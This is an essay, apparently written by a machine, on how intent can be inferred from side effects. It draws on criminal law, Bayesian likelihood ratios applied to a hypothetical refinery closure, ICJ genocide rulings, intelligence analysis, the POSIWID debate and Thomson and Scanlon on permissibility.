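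Some American judges used to tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of what they do. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). David Sandstrom confessed to killing Annie Jessen but denied Montana's charge that he had done so "purposely or knowingly". Citing two mental health experts, his lawyer argued that he lacked either state of mind because of a personality disorder made worse by alcohol. The judge told the jurors about the presumption, they convicted him, and he received a sentence of 100 years.

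The justices unanimously reversed the state court's decision. A reasonable juror might have treated the presumption as conclusive once it was clear that Sandstrom had acted voluntarily and that death was an ordinary consequence of his act. Another might have thought that Sandstrom now had to prove he lacked intent. Either interpretation would have relieved the state of its duty to prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Montana argued that the jurors could have ignored the presumption and convicted him on the basis of what he knew, but the justices answered that nobody could be sure they had done so.

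*Sandstrom* is compatible with the definitional claim. Someone can hold that certainty is a kind of intent and still require a prosecutor to prove that the defendant was certain of the effect. The ruling excludes the approach in *Smith* of inferring what the defendant expected from what a reasonable person would have expected.

*United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), decided the year before, is closer to the refinery. Several companies had exchanged information about prices, and the trial judge told the jurors that the law presumed the companies intended to raise or stabilize prices if the exchanges had that effect. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may not take the question of intent away from jurors in this way. Jurors may infer from an effect on prices that a company knew the effect was probable, but they must be free to weigh the other evidence. The Court also held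 that acting with knowledge of the probable consequences can be enough for a criminal antitrust conviction if the anticompetitive effects actually follow. So prosecutors could not presume what the companies knew, but if they proved it, they might not have to show that the companies aimed to raise prices.

### The surgeon

A surgeon who repairs a knee may be certain that the patient will be in pain for a week. If an effect foreseen as certain counts as intended, she intends the pain. That sounds wrong, because she prescribes painkillers and would be delighted if the patient woke up comfortable.

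Defenders of this view can reply, as Sidgwick might have, that the surgeon intends the pain but is not to blame for it, because the patient needed the operation and agreed to it. But then the surgeon and a torturer both intend pain, and the word "intend" no longer distinguishes someone who is trying to cause pain from someone who only foresees it.

In *Hyam*, Lord Hailsham thought it absurd to say that a surgeon intends to kill a patient just because she knows the operation will very probably be fatal. The case is harder if death is virtually certain and the operation is the patient's only chance. A strict definition based on certainty then seems to lead to the same absurdity, because the surgeon would intend to kill and would need some other defence. Under *Woollin*, as the judges read it in *Matthews and Alleyne*, jurors could accept that she knew death was virtually certain and still decline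 to find that she intended it. This may be the best reason for leaving the direction as unclear as it is, though it also gives jurors very little idea of what to look for.

### The refinery at three levels of certainty

*Woollin* concerns murder, but its threshold can be applied to the refinery. The table assumes that the managers closed the plant only for repairs and that their expectations about prices were correct.

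| What the managers expected | Bentham and Sidgwick | The *Woollin* threshold | *Model Penal Code* |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would have been amazed if prices had not risen | Intended | Jurors could find intent | Knowingly, but not purposely |
| They would have bet on a rise, but imports might have prevented it | Intended | Too uncertain | At most recklessly |
| They saw a real chance of a rise, but on balance did not expect one | Not intended | Too uncertain | At most recklessly |

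Most closures probably belong in the middle row, where the older philosophers and the modern lawyers disagree. If the threshold is certainty, organizations in unpredictable markets will seldom count as intending the side effects of their actions, but if it is probability, almost every company that closes a refinery will. Lord Reid, in a civil case that Duff quotes, thought it neither practicable nor reasonable to draw a line at extreme probability, because likelihood is a matter of degree. Virtual certainty is a less arbitrary threshold than "highly probable", but crossing it does not change the managers' reasons.

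The answer also depends on how an accuser describes the effect. The managers may have been certain that prices would rise at least a little, but thought it only possible that poorer households would be unable to heat their homes. The definitional view implies that they intended the small rise. It does not imply that they intended the cold homes, which are what people are likely to be angry about.

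### The argument from equal blame

The strongest support for the view comes from cases like the aircraft bomber's, where the person who foresees a death seems as wicked as the person who aims at one. Lord Diplock argued in *Hyam* that English law should not distinguish between someone who desires an evil consequence and someone who acts knowing that it is likely. Both show a "willingness to produce the particular evil consequence", and he thought that this willingness was what deserved punishment.

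This argument about punishment is persuasive, at least where the person has no good reason for running the risk, but it does not show that the two people have the same intention. Lord Diplock himself spoke of two states of mind. Lord Cross, who sat with him, was prepared to assume that, strictly speaking, a man who plants a bomb in a crowded street without caring whether it hurts anyone does not intend to injure the people it injures. The Law Commission, the body that advises Parliament on reforming English law, also distinguished intention from foresight in 1978, when it proposed to treat a result as intended if the person "actually intends" it or has no substantial doubt that it will happen.

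Two people can be equally to blame even when their states of mind are quite different. Suppose one man poisons his uncle's well to inherit a farm, while another dumps toxic waste in a village well to save the cost of disposal, certain that somebody will die. A judge might reasonably give them the same sentence. But if the uncle moves house, the first man will try to poison him again, while the second won't care where the villagers go.

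Judges also apply the argument inconsistently. In *Lynch*, a man drove IRA gunmen to a killing because he feared they would shoot him if he refused, and the Law Lords said that he intended to assist the murder. In *Gillick*, they thought that a doctor who prescribes contraceptives to a girl under sixteen could deny intending to assist unlawful sex, even if the doctor knew that the prescription would make it easier. Both the driver and the doctor foresaw that they would be helping someone commit a crime, so the rulings seem to differ because of what the judges thought of the help. In *Feeney*, a discrimination case, even inevitable harm was not enough to prove purpose.

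An accuser who has proved that the fuel company was certain its action would raise prices can say that the company knowingly raised them and must justify doing so. Calling the rise "intended" adds nothing to the proof, and it may mislead a regulator about what the company will do next.

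## The view that side effects are evidence of intent

A regulator who wants to predict what the fuel company will do next needs to know why it closed the refinery, but cannot observe this directly. On the evidential view, the regulator should treat the price rise as a clue, whose strength depends on how likely the same facts would be if the company had not wanted prices to rise.

### Why the price rise proves nothing alone

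A likelihood ratio is how probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The evidence supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and makes no difference if the ratio is 1.

Suppose the managers of a refinery closed it, and they did so either partly to raise prices or only to repair the pipes. Prices rise in both cases because there is less fuel on the market. The rise is equally probable under either explanation, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and it is not evidence that the managers intended to raise prices.

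Proof that the managers foresaw the rise is little better as evidence of intent. Managers who wanted higher prices must have thought a rise at least possible, but if nine in ten honest repairers would have thought so too, the likelihood ratio is only 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1. Proof that the managers never thought about prices would be much more informative. It would clear them of intending the rise, because nobody can act in order to cause an effect that never crossed their mind.

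### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that companies carry out one in ten closures like this one to raise prices. This 10% is the prior, the probability before anyone looks at the details of the case. To update it, we write it as odds of 1 to 9 and apply a simple rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The company closed the refinery in January, when fuel stocks were low. Suppose 80% of companies that wanted higher prices would close at such a time, and 40% of companies that only wanted to make repairs would too, since pipes also crack in cold weather. The timing is then twice as likely if the company wanted higher prices (0.8 / 0.4 = 2). This raises the odds that it did from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%.

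The company then keeps the refinery shut for weeks after the repairs are done. Suppose half of the companies that wanted higher prices would do this, but only one in twenty honest repairers would, perhaps while waiting for a safety certificate. The delay is then 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 times as likely if the company wanted higher prices, so the odds that it did rise to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%.

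The long closure is strong evidence because honest companies rarely stay closed that long, even though half of dishonest ones wouldn't either. An accuser who counts it against the company would also have had to count an on-time reopening in its favour, since the ratio would then have been 0.5 / 0.95 and the probability would have fallen from 18% back to about 10%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the timing and the long closure are independent among companies with the same intent, which may not be true. Suppose safety inspectors are so busy in winter that the only honest companies to reopen late are ones that closed when stocks were low. One honest company in twenty still reopens late, but among the 40% that closed when stocks were low, the share is 0.05 / 0.4, or one in eight. If companies that wanted higher prices behave as before, the ratio for the long closure drops from 10 to 4,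 and the final probability drops from 69% to 47%.

Accusers probably overcount evidence more often than they undercount it, because one innocent cause can produce several suspicious details. For example, a company that cannot find enough welders may skip its usual tender, start work late and overrun. But dependence between details can also strengthen a case. If honest companies reopened late only in summer, a late reopening in winter would be nearly conclusive.

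### Signs that discriminate

Evidence with a likelihood ratio well above 1 comes from actions that an agent would rarely take unless it wanted the effect.

| Sign | Why it suggests intent | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refused a cheaper alternative that would have avoided the harm | People don't usually pay extra for a harm they would rather avoid | The alternative had a drawback that outsiders cannot see |
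| The agent acted when the effect would be largest, or just after it gained a reason to want it | An agent indifferent to the effect would have no reason to choose that moment | The same event gave it an honest reason to act |
| It departed from its usual procedure | People with a reason they cannot give avoid meetings where they would have to give one | There was an emergency |
| Its measures went further than its stated aim required | The stated aim does not explain the excess | It was being cautious, or misjudged what was needed |
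| It worked to make sure the effect happened | People rarely protect a result they don't care about | The same steps also served the stated aim |
| It did not correct the harm after someone pointed it out | An agent that regretted the harm would probably have stopped it if that was cheap | Stopping it was expensive, or the warning never reached anyone in charge |

Failing to correct a harm is weaker evidence of intent than trying to cause it, because a company that doesn't care whether people can heat their homes may ignore complaints just as readily as one that profits when they can't.

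### The *Arlington Heights* factors

American judges have used a similar list since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp* in 1977. A nonprofit developer wanted to build racially integrated housing for low- and moderate-income people in Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb. The village refused to rezone the land, which it had reserved for single-family homes. Minorities made up 18% of the Chicago area's population but 40% of the income groups said to be eligible for the housing, so the refusal arguably hurt them disproportionately.

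The justices held that an unequal effect may be "an important starting point" but rarely proves a discriminatory purpose. They made an exception for patterns that only race could explain, citing *Yick Wo* (1886), in which San Francisco had refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese applicants while granting them to nearly all other applicants. Officials who cared only about the risk of fire would almost never have produced that pattern, so the effect alone was very strong evidence of discriminatory intent.

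In less extreme cases, judges look at the history behind a decision, the events leading up to it, and any departure from the usual procedure or from the usual reasons for deciding. They also read minutes, reports and statements from the time. The justices gave the example of a town that had always zoned a site for apartments and suddenly changed the zoning when it learned of plans for integrated housing. They also cited a case in which Lawton, Oklahoma, had refused to rezone a former school site for low-income housing. All the surrounding land was zoned for high-density homes, and the city's current and former planning directors testified that there was no zoning reason to treat the site differently.

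Arlington Heights had done nothing so suspicious. It had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959 and adopted the policy it relied on long before the developer arrived. It followed its usual procedure and held two extra hearings. The plaintiffs pointed out that nobody had asked the village planner for an opinion. The justices agreed that this was "curious", but the plaintiffs had not shown what part the planner normally played. Without knowing how often the village decided such requests without the planner, nobody could tell whether the omission was evidence of intent. The plaintiffs lost their constitutional claim.

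It would have been enough for the plaintiffs to prove that a discriminatory purpose was "a motivating factor" for the village, even if it was not the only or main one. This standard suits organizations, which often act for several reasons at once.

### The only reasonable inference

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, demands much stronger evidence when one state accuses another of genocide. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part, which governments seldom put in writing. In a 2007 case about Bosnia, the judges said that a pattern of conduct is evidence of this intent only if it "could only point to the existence of such intent". Keith (2015), one of the court's judges, quotes the passage in a separate opinion, *Application of Genocide Convention*.

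*Application of Genocide Convention* (2015), the International Court of Justice's main judgment in that case, ruled on genocide claims that Croatia and Serbia had made against each other. The court held that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the pattern of conduct, and it rejected both claims. It found that Croatian forces had caused serious harm to Serbs during and after Operation Storm, a 1995 offensive, but not on a scale that could reasonably point only to genocidal intent. It also found that Serb forces' violence against Croats could be explained as an attempt to drive them out, so it did not infer that those forces had intended to destroy them.

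*From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argued in May that the International Court of Justice's approach was designed to make findings of genocide rare. On 19 November, the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017 against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. It was the first time the court had found that a state had committed genocide, according to *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (AFP, 2026).

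*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026) reports the judges' findings on the scale of the violence. At least 10,000 people died, more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh, and the operations wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages. Myanmar said its forces were fighting an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The judges accepted that those attacks happened, but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations".

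In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges of the International Court of Justice considered several signs of intent, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations, the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, sexual violence, the targeting of children, and the systematic nature and scale of the attacks. They also considered the burning and razing of Rohingya villages combined with the organized resettlement of other communities on the land, which an army only looking for insurgents has no obvious reason to do.

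But a likelihood ratio depends on which explanations an observer compares, so evidence against one innocent explanation may not rule out another. The six dissenting judges thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of what Myanmar had done. An army that wanted to drive the Rohingya out might well have burned their villages and given the land to others, so although the burning is strong evidence against counter-insurgency, it is much weaker evidence against displacement.

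Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. An army can intend both to drive out part of a group and to destroy part of it. Evidence of displacement therefore helps the accused state only if displacement could explain the whole pattern without an intent to destroy.

The accused state doesn't have to prove its innocence. An earlier article in Just Security, a legal journal, argued that signs such as extreme brutality support an inference of genocidal intent without creating a presumption of it. Myanmar could explain those signs or run a higher risk that the judges would infer that intent.

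In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic writes that the majority kept the strict test for genocidal intent but assessed the evidence much more flexibly than in earlier cases. He finds some merit in the dissenters' complaint that this undermined the test, but considers the majority's approach legitimate overall. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, worry that the ruling makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

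### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government's purpose was also in dispute in two American lawsuits in 2026. They grew out of failed negotiations between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that restricts defence contractors' use of its products in Pentagon work.

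The supply chain risk label was bound to cost Anthropic business. The question was whether the government wanted to protect its systems or to punish the company for its criticism. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August, a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and called one designation "unlawful retaliation".

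In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The rulings concern different designations and legal rules, so they do not strictly contradict each other.

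The case shows that timing can be weak evidence of intent. The government acted after Anthropic had refused its terms and criticized its views. Officials who wanted to punish the company would have acted then, but so would officials who had just become worried that it might restrict its models. Better evidence would be whether other suppliers that set similar limits without criticizing the Pentagon were treated the same way, or whether simply ending the contract would have removed the danger. Even if the fear was real and reasonable, some officials may also have wanted to punish Anthropic.

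### Capability and intention

Intelligence analysts distinguish what a rival state could do from what it intends to do. They can count tanks on a satellite photograph, but the photograph doesn't show whether anyone plans to use them. Governments can also change their plans much faster than they can build an army, which is one reason military planners often prepare for what a rival could do.

In October 1973, Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal. It had held exercises there many times, and Israeli military intelligence thought this was probably another one. The troops would have looked much the same whether they were training or preparing to attack. In the last two days before the attack, the Soviet Union hurriedly evacuated its advisers' families from Egypt and Syria. This was better evidence of a coming attack because an exercise would not have put the families in danger.

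Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described a procedure for such problems in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He called it the analysis of competing hypotheses. It has eight steps:

1. List the plausible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the matter differently.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one, including anything you would expect to see but don't.
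3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete evidence that does not help to choose between them.
5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove hypotheses instead of trying to confirm them.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if they were wrong or deceptive.
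7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not just the favourite.
8. Say what future events would suggest that the conclusion is mistaken.

Heuer compared evidence that fits every hypothesis to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not what the illness is. In his example, an analyst must predict whether Iraq will retaliate for an American attack on its intelligence headquarters. Saddam Hussein's public statement that he would not retaliate fits every hypothesis, because he might say this whatever he was planning. An analyst studying the refinery would drop the price rise from the evidence because it also fits every hypothesis.

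Tests of the method have had disappointing results. Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that it reduced people's tendency to favour the hypothesis they already held, but only among those with no experience of intelligence analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, compared analysts newly trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then combining several analysts' estimates reduced the average error by 61%.

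The researchers could calculate the right answer to that task, so the result provides little evidence about whether the method helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. That may be its main use for questions of motive. But the result suggests that an observer who fills in the table carefully may still badly misjudge how likely each hypothesis is. Marking evidence as "consistent" or "inconsistent" also hides the difference between a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 10, and the table has no place to record that two items share a cause.

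### Costly signals

When an organization knows that people suspect its motives, it can try to show them that they are wrong. A denial does little to reassure them, because honest repairers and profiteers would both issue one. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) examines how governments make their threats believable, and its reasoning also applies to reassurances. A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would lose too much by imitating.

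Fearon distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. A government can sink costs by doing something it must pay for whatever happens next, such as mobilizing troops. It can also tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.

The fuel company could sign a binding promise to give its customers any extra money that its other refineries earn during the closure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of honest repairers would sign such a promise but only 3% of companies that wanted higher prices would. The likelihood ratio for signing is 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.1, so a company whose probability of intent stood at 69% would fall back to about 18%. If it didn't sign, the probability would rise only to about 75%, because most honest companies wouldn't sign either.

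A large donation to charity would be much less convincing. It might cost as much as the promise, but a company profiting from a shortage could afford it as easily as an honest one, and an expensive signal is convincing only if it costs insincere companies more than sincere ones.

### Are priors about motive just guesses?

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows what share of companies close refineries to raise prices. The 10% in the worked example is made up, and the answer depends heavily on it. This table uses the original ratios of 2 for the timing and 10 for the long closure, treated as independent.

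| Prior | After the timing | After the long closure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 69% |
| 30% | 46% | 90% |
| 50% | 67% | 95% |

Two people who agree about every piece of evidence can still reach opposite conclusions if one of them distrusted the company from the start. The arithmetic may make things worse if it lets them present a prejudice as a calculation.

This is a serious objection, but avoiding numbers doesn't solve the problem. Someone who says the company "obviously" wanted higher prices is also assuming something about how often companies behave that way, and an unstated assumption is harder to challenge. Writing the prior down also makes double counting easier to notice. If people set a high prior because the company stood to gain, they should not then treat its higher earnings as fresh evidence.

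An observer can also work backwards from a conclusion to the prior it requires. With a combined likelihood ratio of 20, intent is more likely than not for anyone whose prior was above about 5%. Being 95% sure requires a prior of almost 50%, so a person who began with mild suspicion should not claim to be certain. When reasonable priors lead to very different answers, the observer should report the whole range, or report only the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own prior.

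The likelihoods are guesses too, although an investigator can check some of them. A regulator could use repair records to find out how often refineries stay shut after the work is finished. It would be much harder to find out how often companies that want higher prices keep their refineries shut this way, because few would admit it.

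## The view that an organization's purpose is what it keeps doing

Few companies would admit to closing a refinery to raise prices. Some people therefore suggest ignoring what an organization says it wants and inferring its purpose from its behaviour. Their slogan, "the purpose of a system is what it does", comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of how machines, living things and organizations regulate themselves. People often shorten the slogan to POSIWID. Veryard, in *Approach*, credits the acronym to Bill Livingstone, who had heard Beer use the phrase in a 1986 speech.

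### What Beer meant by it

In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), Beer complained about a car company that supplied spare parts by moving them between repair shops. The parts came so slowly that other things went wrong with his car before his garage could finish the first repair. The company may have seen this as a way to tie up less money in parts, but Beer saw it as a system for not supplying them. He conceded that such examples might be absurd but thought they showed that a purpose is something an observer attributes to a system.

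Different observers will attribute different purposes to the same organization. Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, called these attributions "probably idiosyncratic". He recalled that the biggest confusion of his career was over the purpose of a health system, a question with as many answers as there were interests involved.

The maxim was a working rule to keep analysts from wasting time on mission statements. In *What is cybernetics?*, Beer (2002) said that it "stands for bald fact", which he thought a better starting point than assumptions about good intentions or moral judgements. He had already applied the rule to Soviet central planning in *World in Torment* (Beer, 1992). There he wrote that whether the planners meant well was "not relevant", and argued that their system was bound to fail because it took too much freedom away from its parts.

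An analyst following Beer would record that closing the refinery cuts the fuel supply, prices rise, and the company's other refineries earn more, without saying whether the managers wanted any of this.

### Describing a system and accusing its managers

People now use the slogan in two ways. Some use it descriptively, as Beer mostly did, to remind themselves to study what a system actually does. A safety inspector thinks this way when she checks whether a valve closes instead of relying on the manual. Others use it to accuse, arguing that if an organization keeps causing the same harm, the people who run it probably want that harm, whatever they say.

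Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting by assuming that a system's results are "precisely what it was designed to do". On this account, if innocent people sit in dangerous jails because they cannot afford bail, the system is working correctly. Dash wants readers to stop excusing institutions because they mean well and start changing them, and the slogan may help with that. But the word "designed" also suggests that somebody chose the result.

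Livingstone held that a system's purpose is, by definition, whatever it does, and said that he had never met a counterexample. His definition makes counterexamples impossible, because anything a system did would count as its purpose. Under this definition, saying that a fuel company's purpose is to raise prices means only that it raises them. Anyone who then concludes that its managers wanted higher prices has switched to the ordinary meaning of "purpose".

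### The hospital and the buses

Scott Alexander attacked the slogan in April 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If it were true, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure everyone it can, but cancer is hard to cure. The buses are there to move people, and the carbon dioxide is a side effect. An organization can therefore do something consistently because it is falling short of its goal or because pursuing that goal has side effects.

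Alexander also searched social media for people using the slogan. Most only praised it. Those who applied it to a particular case nearly always picked the result they disliked most and concluded that evil people had designed the system to produce it.

One of the better replies is Reddy's (2025) *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes …*. Reddy agrees that the slogan is a poor guide when an organization faces a hard problem, as a cancer hospital does. But some bad results come from how an organization rewards and punishes its staff, and it could get different results by changing its structure. Britain's Civil Service may see itself as a force for rapid change, but Reddy thinks it absurd to call this its purpose when it rewards caution and slowness.

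Alexander answered that "purpose" and "goal" mean the same thing, so we can say that the Civil Service aims at rapid change and that bad incentives prevent it. Reddy replied that individuals have goals, while systems have purposes. An institution's founders may have wanted one thing, its present leaders another, and its staff mainly promotion. An average of these might be a goal that nobody holds.

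By a system's purpose, Reddy means roughly the role it plays in its surroundings, and he allows that its structure can produce bad results without anyone having consciously arranged them. The Civil Service could have slowness as its purpose in this sense even if every official in it were impatient for change. This is a difficulty for anyone who equates an organization's purpose with somebody's goal, but it doesn't help someone accusing the organization of bad intent.

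### What Alexander conceded

In a follow-up post, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander accepted the most popular defence of the slogan as good advice, namely that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. He also accepted that it makes sense to talk this way about systems nobody designed, and that specialists may choose to study organizations as black boxes.

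He still rejected the slogan, because it implies that a hidden purpose is the only possible explanation. Housing may be expensive because homeowners want to protect their property values, but also because residents like quiet suburbs, environmentalists want to keep land wild, and activists fear gentrification. The slogan encourages people to pick the most sinister explanation. He also counted about half a dozen incompatible meanings that defenders gave the slogan, and thought they should say what they meant instead.

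*A Constructivist's View of POSIWID* (Harish, 2022) quotes Beer's negative version of the view, that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do "what it consistently fails to do". Alexander's counterexample was Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. An observer who assumes that the service is trying to keep them out will predict that it questions security staff and intercepts messages, but would have no idea what it will do next if Beer's rule forbade that assumption.

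### Intent as what an organization steers toward

Alexander's argument about Iran suggests a stronger version of the view. If we attribute purposes in order to predict behaviour, perhaps an organization intends whatever its information-gathering and decision-making steer toward, regardless of what its members consciously think. We can call this functional intent.

Suppose the fuel company's planners propose several closure dates each year, and its finance department rejects any date that would lower the group's earnings. The planners learn which dates are accepted. After a few years, every closure falls in a month when fuel is scarce, because that is when the group's other refineries earn the most. Nobody was trying to cause a shortage, since the planners were thinking about when welders were available and the accountants about earnings. But someone who assumed the company wanted a shortage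 would predict the next closure date better than someone who had read its safety policy.

The case for calling this intent is that the pattern is too useful to the company to be an accident, since careless planners would have scattered the closures across the calendar. In the New Books Network interview *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"*, about his book on Beer's ideas, Davies says that a system is not conscious but has "consistent patterns of response to stimuli". Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been a simple report on anyone's inner state, and that lawyers routinely infer or impute it to serve institutional goals such as allocating blame. Functional talk of intent is therefore familiar in law, but that doesn't make it accurate, because a court may have good reasons to impute an intent that nobody had.

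Functional intent is also broad enough to include a thermostat, which steers a room toward 20 degrees but which nobody would hold responsible for the heating bill. If a newspaper reported that the fuel company "intended" the shortage in this sense, most readers would imagine a meeting where someone proposed it. It would be clearer, and still damaging, to report that the company's approval process favoured dates when fuel was scarce.

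*The Purpose of a System is what it Rewards* (robotelvis, 2025) proposes looking at what an organization rewards as one way to find out what it steers toward. The bus system, for example, does not give anyone a bonus for emitting carbon dioxide. But Daniel V commented on the post that reward schemes can be badly designed, and that organizations also reward the steps toward a goal. A political party may reward its fundraisers most visibly, although it wants the money to win power and wants power to change the law.

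### Blocking the effect

A better test is whether the organization would try to restore the effect if something blocked it.

Alexander imagined telling a cancer hospital that its cure rate was about to rise to 70%, but that it could return to 66% by pushing one of its doctors to start drinking again. The hospital would fire whoever suggested this. Similarly, if New York bought electric buses, nobody at the bus company would burn diesel just to replace the lost emissions. But suppose the government released enough reserve fuel each January to keep prices flat. If the fuel company's finance department then started approving closures in November instead, the company would be acting like Bratman's pilot, who follows the children to their new school, even if none of its staff saw themselves that way.

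In a reply to Alexander, Leah Libresco Sargeant drew a similar test from the doctrine of double effect. She asked whether the system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad. Alexander found this interesting but worried that people within a system may answer differently. A charity's board, donors and junior staff might gladly help the poor just as much without paying the chief executive, while the chief executive would not, and the charity's actions are a compromise among them all.

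Sargeant's question is also a weaker test than asking whether the organization would restore the effect. A company that didn't care about prices might refuse to change a closure date because rescheduling is a nuisance, but it wouldn't spend money to bring back a price rise that someone else had prevented.

Even restoring the effect can have an innocent explanation. When the government releases its fuel reserves, an honest company might decide that fuel is now plentiful enough to close a second refinery for overdue repairs. Prices would then rise again, though nobody intended it. To rule this out, an investigator would need to know whether the second refinery needed the work and whether the company would have closed it anyway.

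### Ten Januaries

Suppose the company closes the same refinery every January for ten years, and prices rise every time. After the second winter, the energy regulator sends the directors a report showing that the closures caused the rises. The directors might have overlooked the effect once or twice, but they could hardly read the report, watch the same thing happen eight more times and still not expect it. Repeating an action after being told its effect is therefore strong evidence of foresight, provided the report reached whoever decides on the closures.

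Continuing a practice with known results is weaker evidence of intent than of knowledge. One of Alexander's commenters, Rob, argued that anyone who keeps a system going despite knowing its results tacitly accepts them as its real purpose. He cited a joke about a man whose outdoor cats keep getting eaten by coyotes. Each time, the man gets another cat from the shelter, and his neighbour remarks that he seems to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes. The man knows what will happen and deserves blame for it. But he wants a cat, and he would leave a coyote-proof fence intact if his neighbour built one.

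Organizations have other reasons to repeat a harm they don't want. Beer described one in 1992, when he complained that when a policy fails, governments tend to conclude that they haven't pursued it vigorously enough. The table lists some explanations for the ten closures and what we would expect to see if each were true.

| Why the closures continue | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Inertia: an old maintenance contract specifies January, and nobody has reopened it | The date moves when the contract ends or a director insists |
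| Cost: welders charge much more in May | The date moves if someone else pays the difference |
| Divided authority: the engineers choose the date, the traders see the prices, and neither can overrule the other | The date moves once one manager is responsible for both |
| A failed remedy: the managers think that a faster closure will solve the problem | The plan changes every year, and prices still rise |
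| The company wants higher prices | If the date has to move, the company looks for another way to restrict supply |

The ten closures also overlap as evidence. If one contract fixed all the dates, the likelihood ratio for the whole series might be barely higher than for a single closure. The later closures would be much stronger evidence if the contract had expired in the fourth year and the directors had still chosen January every year since, even though welders were by then cheaper in May.

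An observer may also be looking at the wrong system. Alexander writes that some groups in San Francisco build homeless shelters while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Their efforts partly cancel out, and treating them as one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness makes the city harder to understand. The refinery's closures might likewise continue because government safety inspectors visit only in January and the plant must shut for their visits. In that case the company and the inspectors produce the shortage together, and changing the inspection date might end it.

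## The view that observers should judge conduct and leave intent aside

A regulator may never learn why the fuel company closed its refinery in January, and some philosophers and lawyers think it often doesn't need to. It can ask instead whether the state of the pipes justified the closure and whether the company took reasonable care to limit the harm. Records of repairs and fuel stocks may be enough to answer both questions.

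### Permissibility and intention

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a dying patient in great pain who wants the only drug that will relieve it, although the drug will also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and gives him the drug, glad that he will die. Thomson thought the doctor had a serious moral fault, but she did not think it followed that the doctor must withhold the drug, or that the patient must wait for a doctor with better intentions.

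In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon gives an example that Thomson suggested to him. A commander describes a raid that will destroy a munitions plant, kill some civilians and probably weaken public support for the war, and asks the Prime Minister whether it is permissible. The sensible questions are how much the plant matters and how many people will die. It would be odd for the Prime Minister to reply that the answer depends on whether the commander would be aiming at the deaths.

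Scanlon's explanation is that moral principles are mainly for people deciding what to do. Someone tempted to break a promise for money should keep it because they promised, not because breaking it would be greedy. Their greed matters when other people later judge how they made the decision.

Scanlon can still treat Bratman's two bombers differently. He assumes that the rules of war allow deadly force only when it serves a military objective, care is taken to spare civilians, and the losses are proportionate to the objective's value. Terror Bomber's raid is unjustified because terrorizing civilians, unlike destroying a munitions plant, is not a military objective. A raid that would both destroy the plant and demoralize the country is permissible only if destroying the plant would be enough to justify it.

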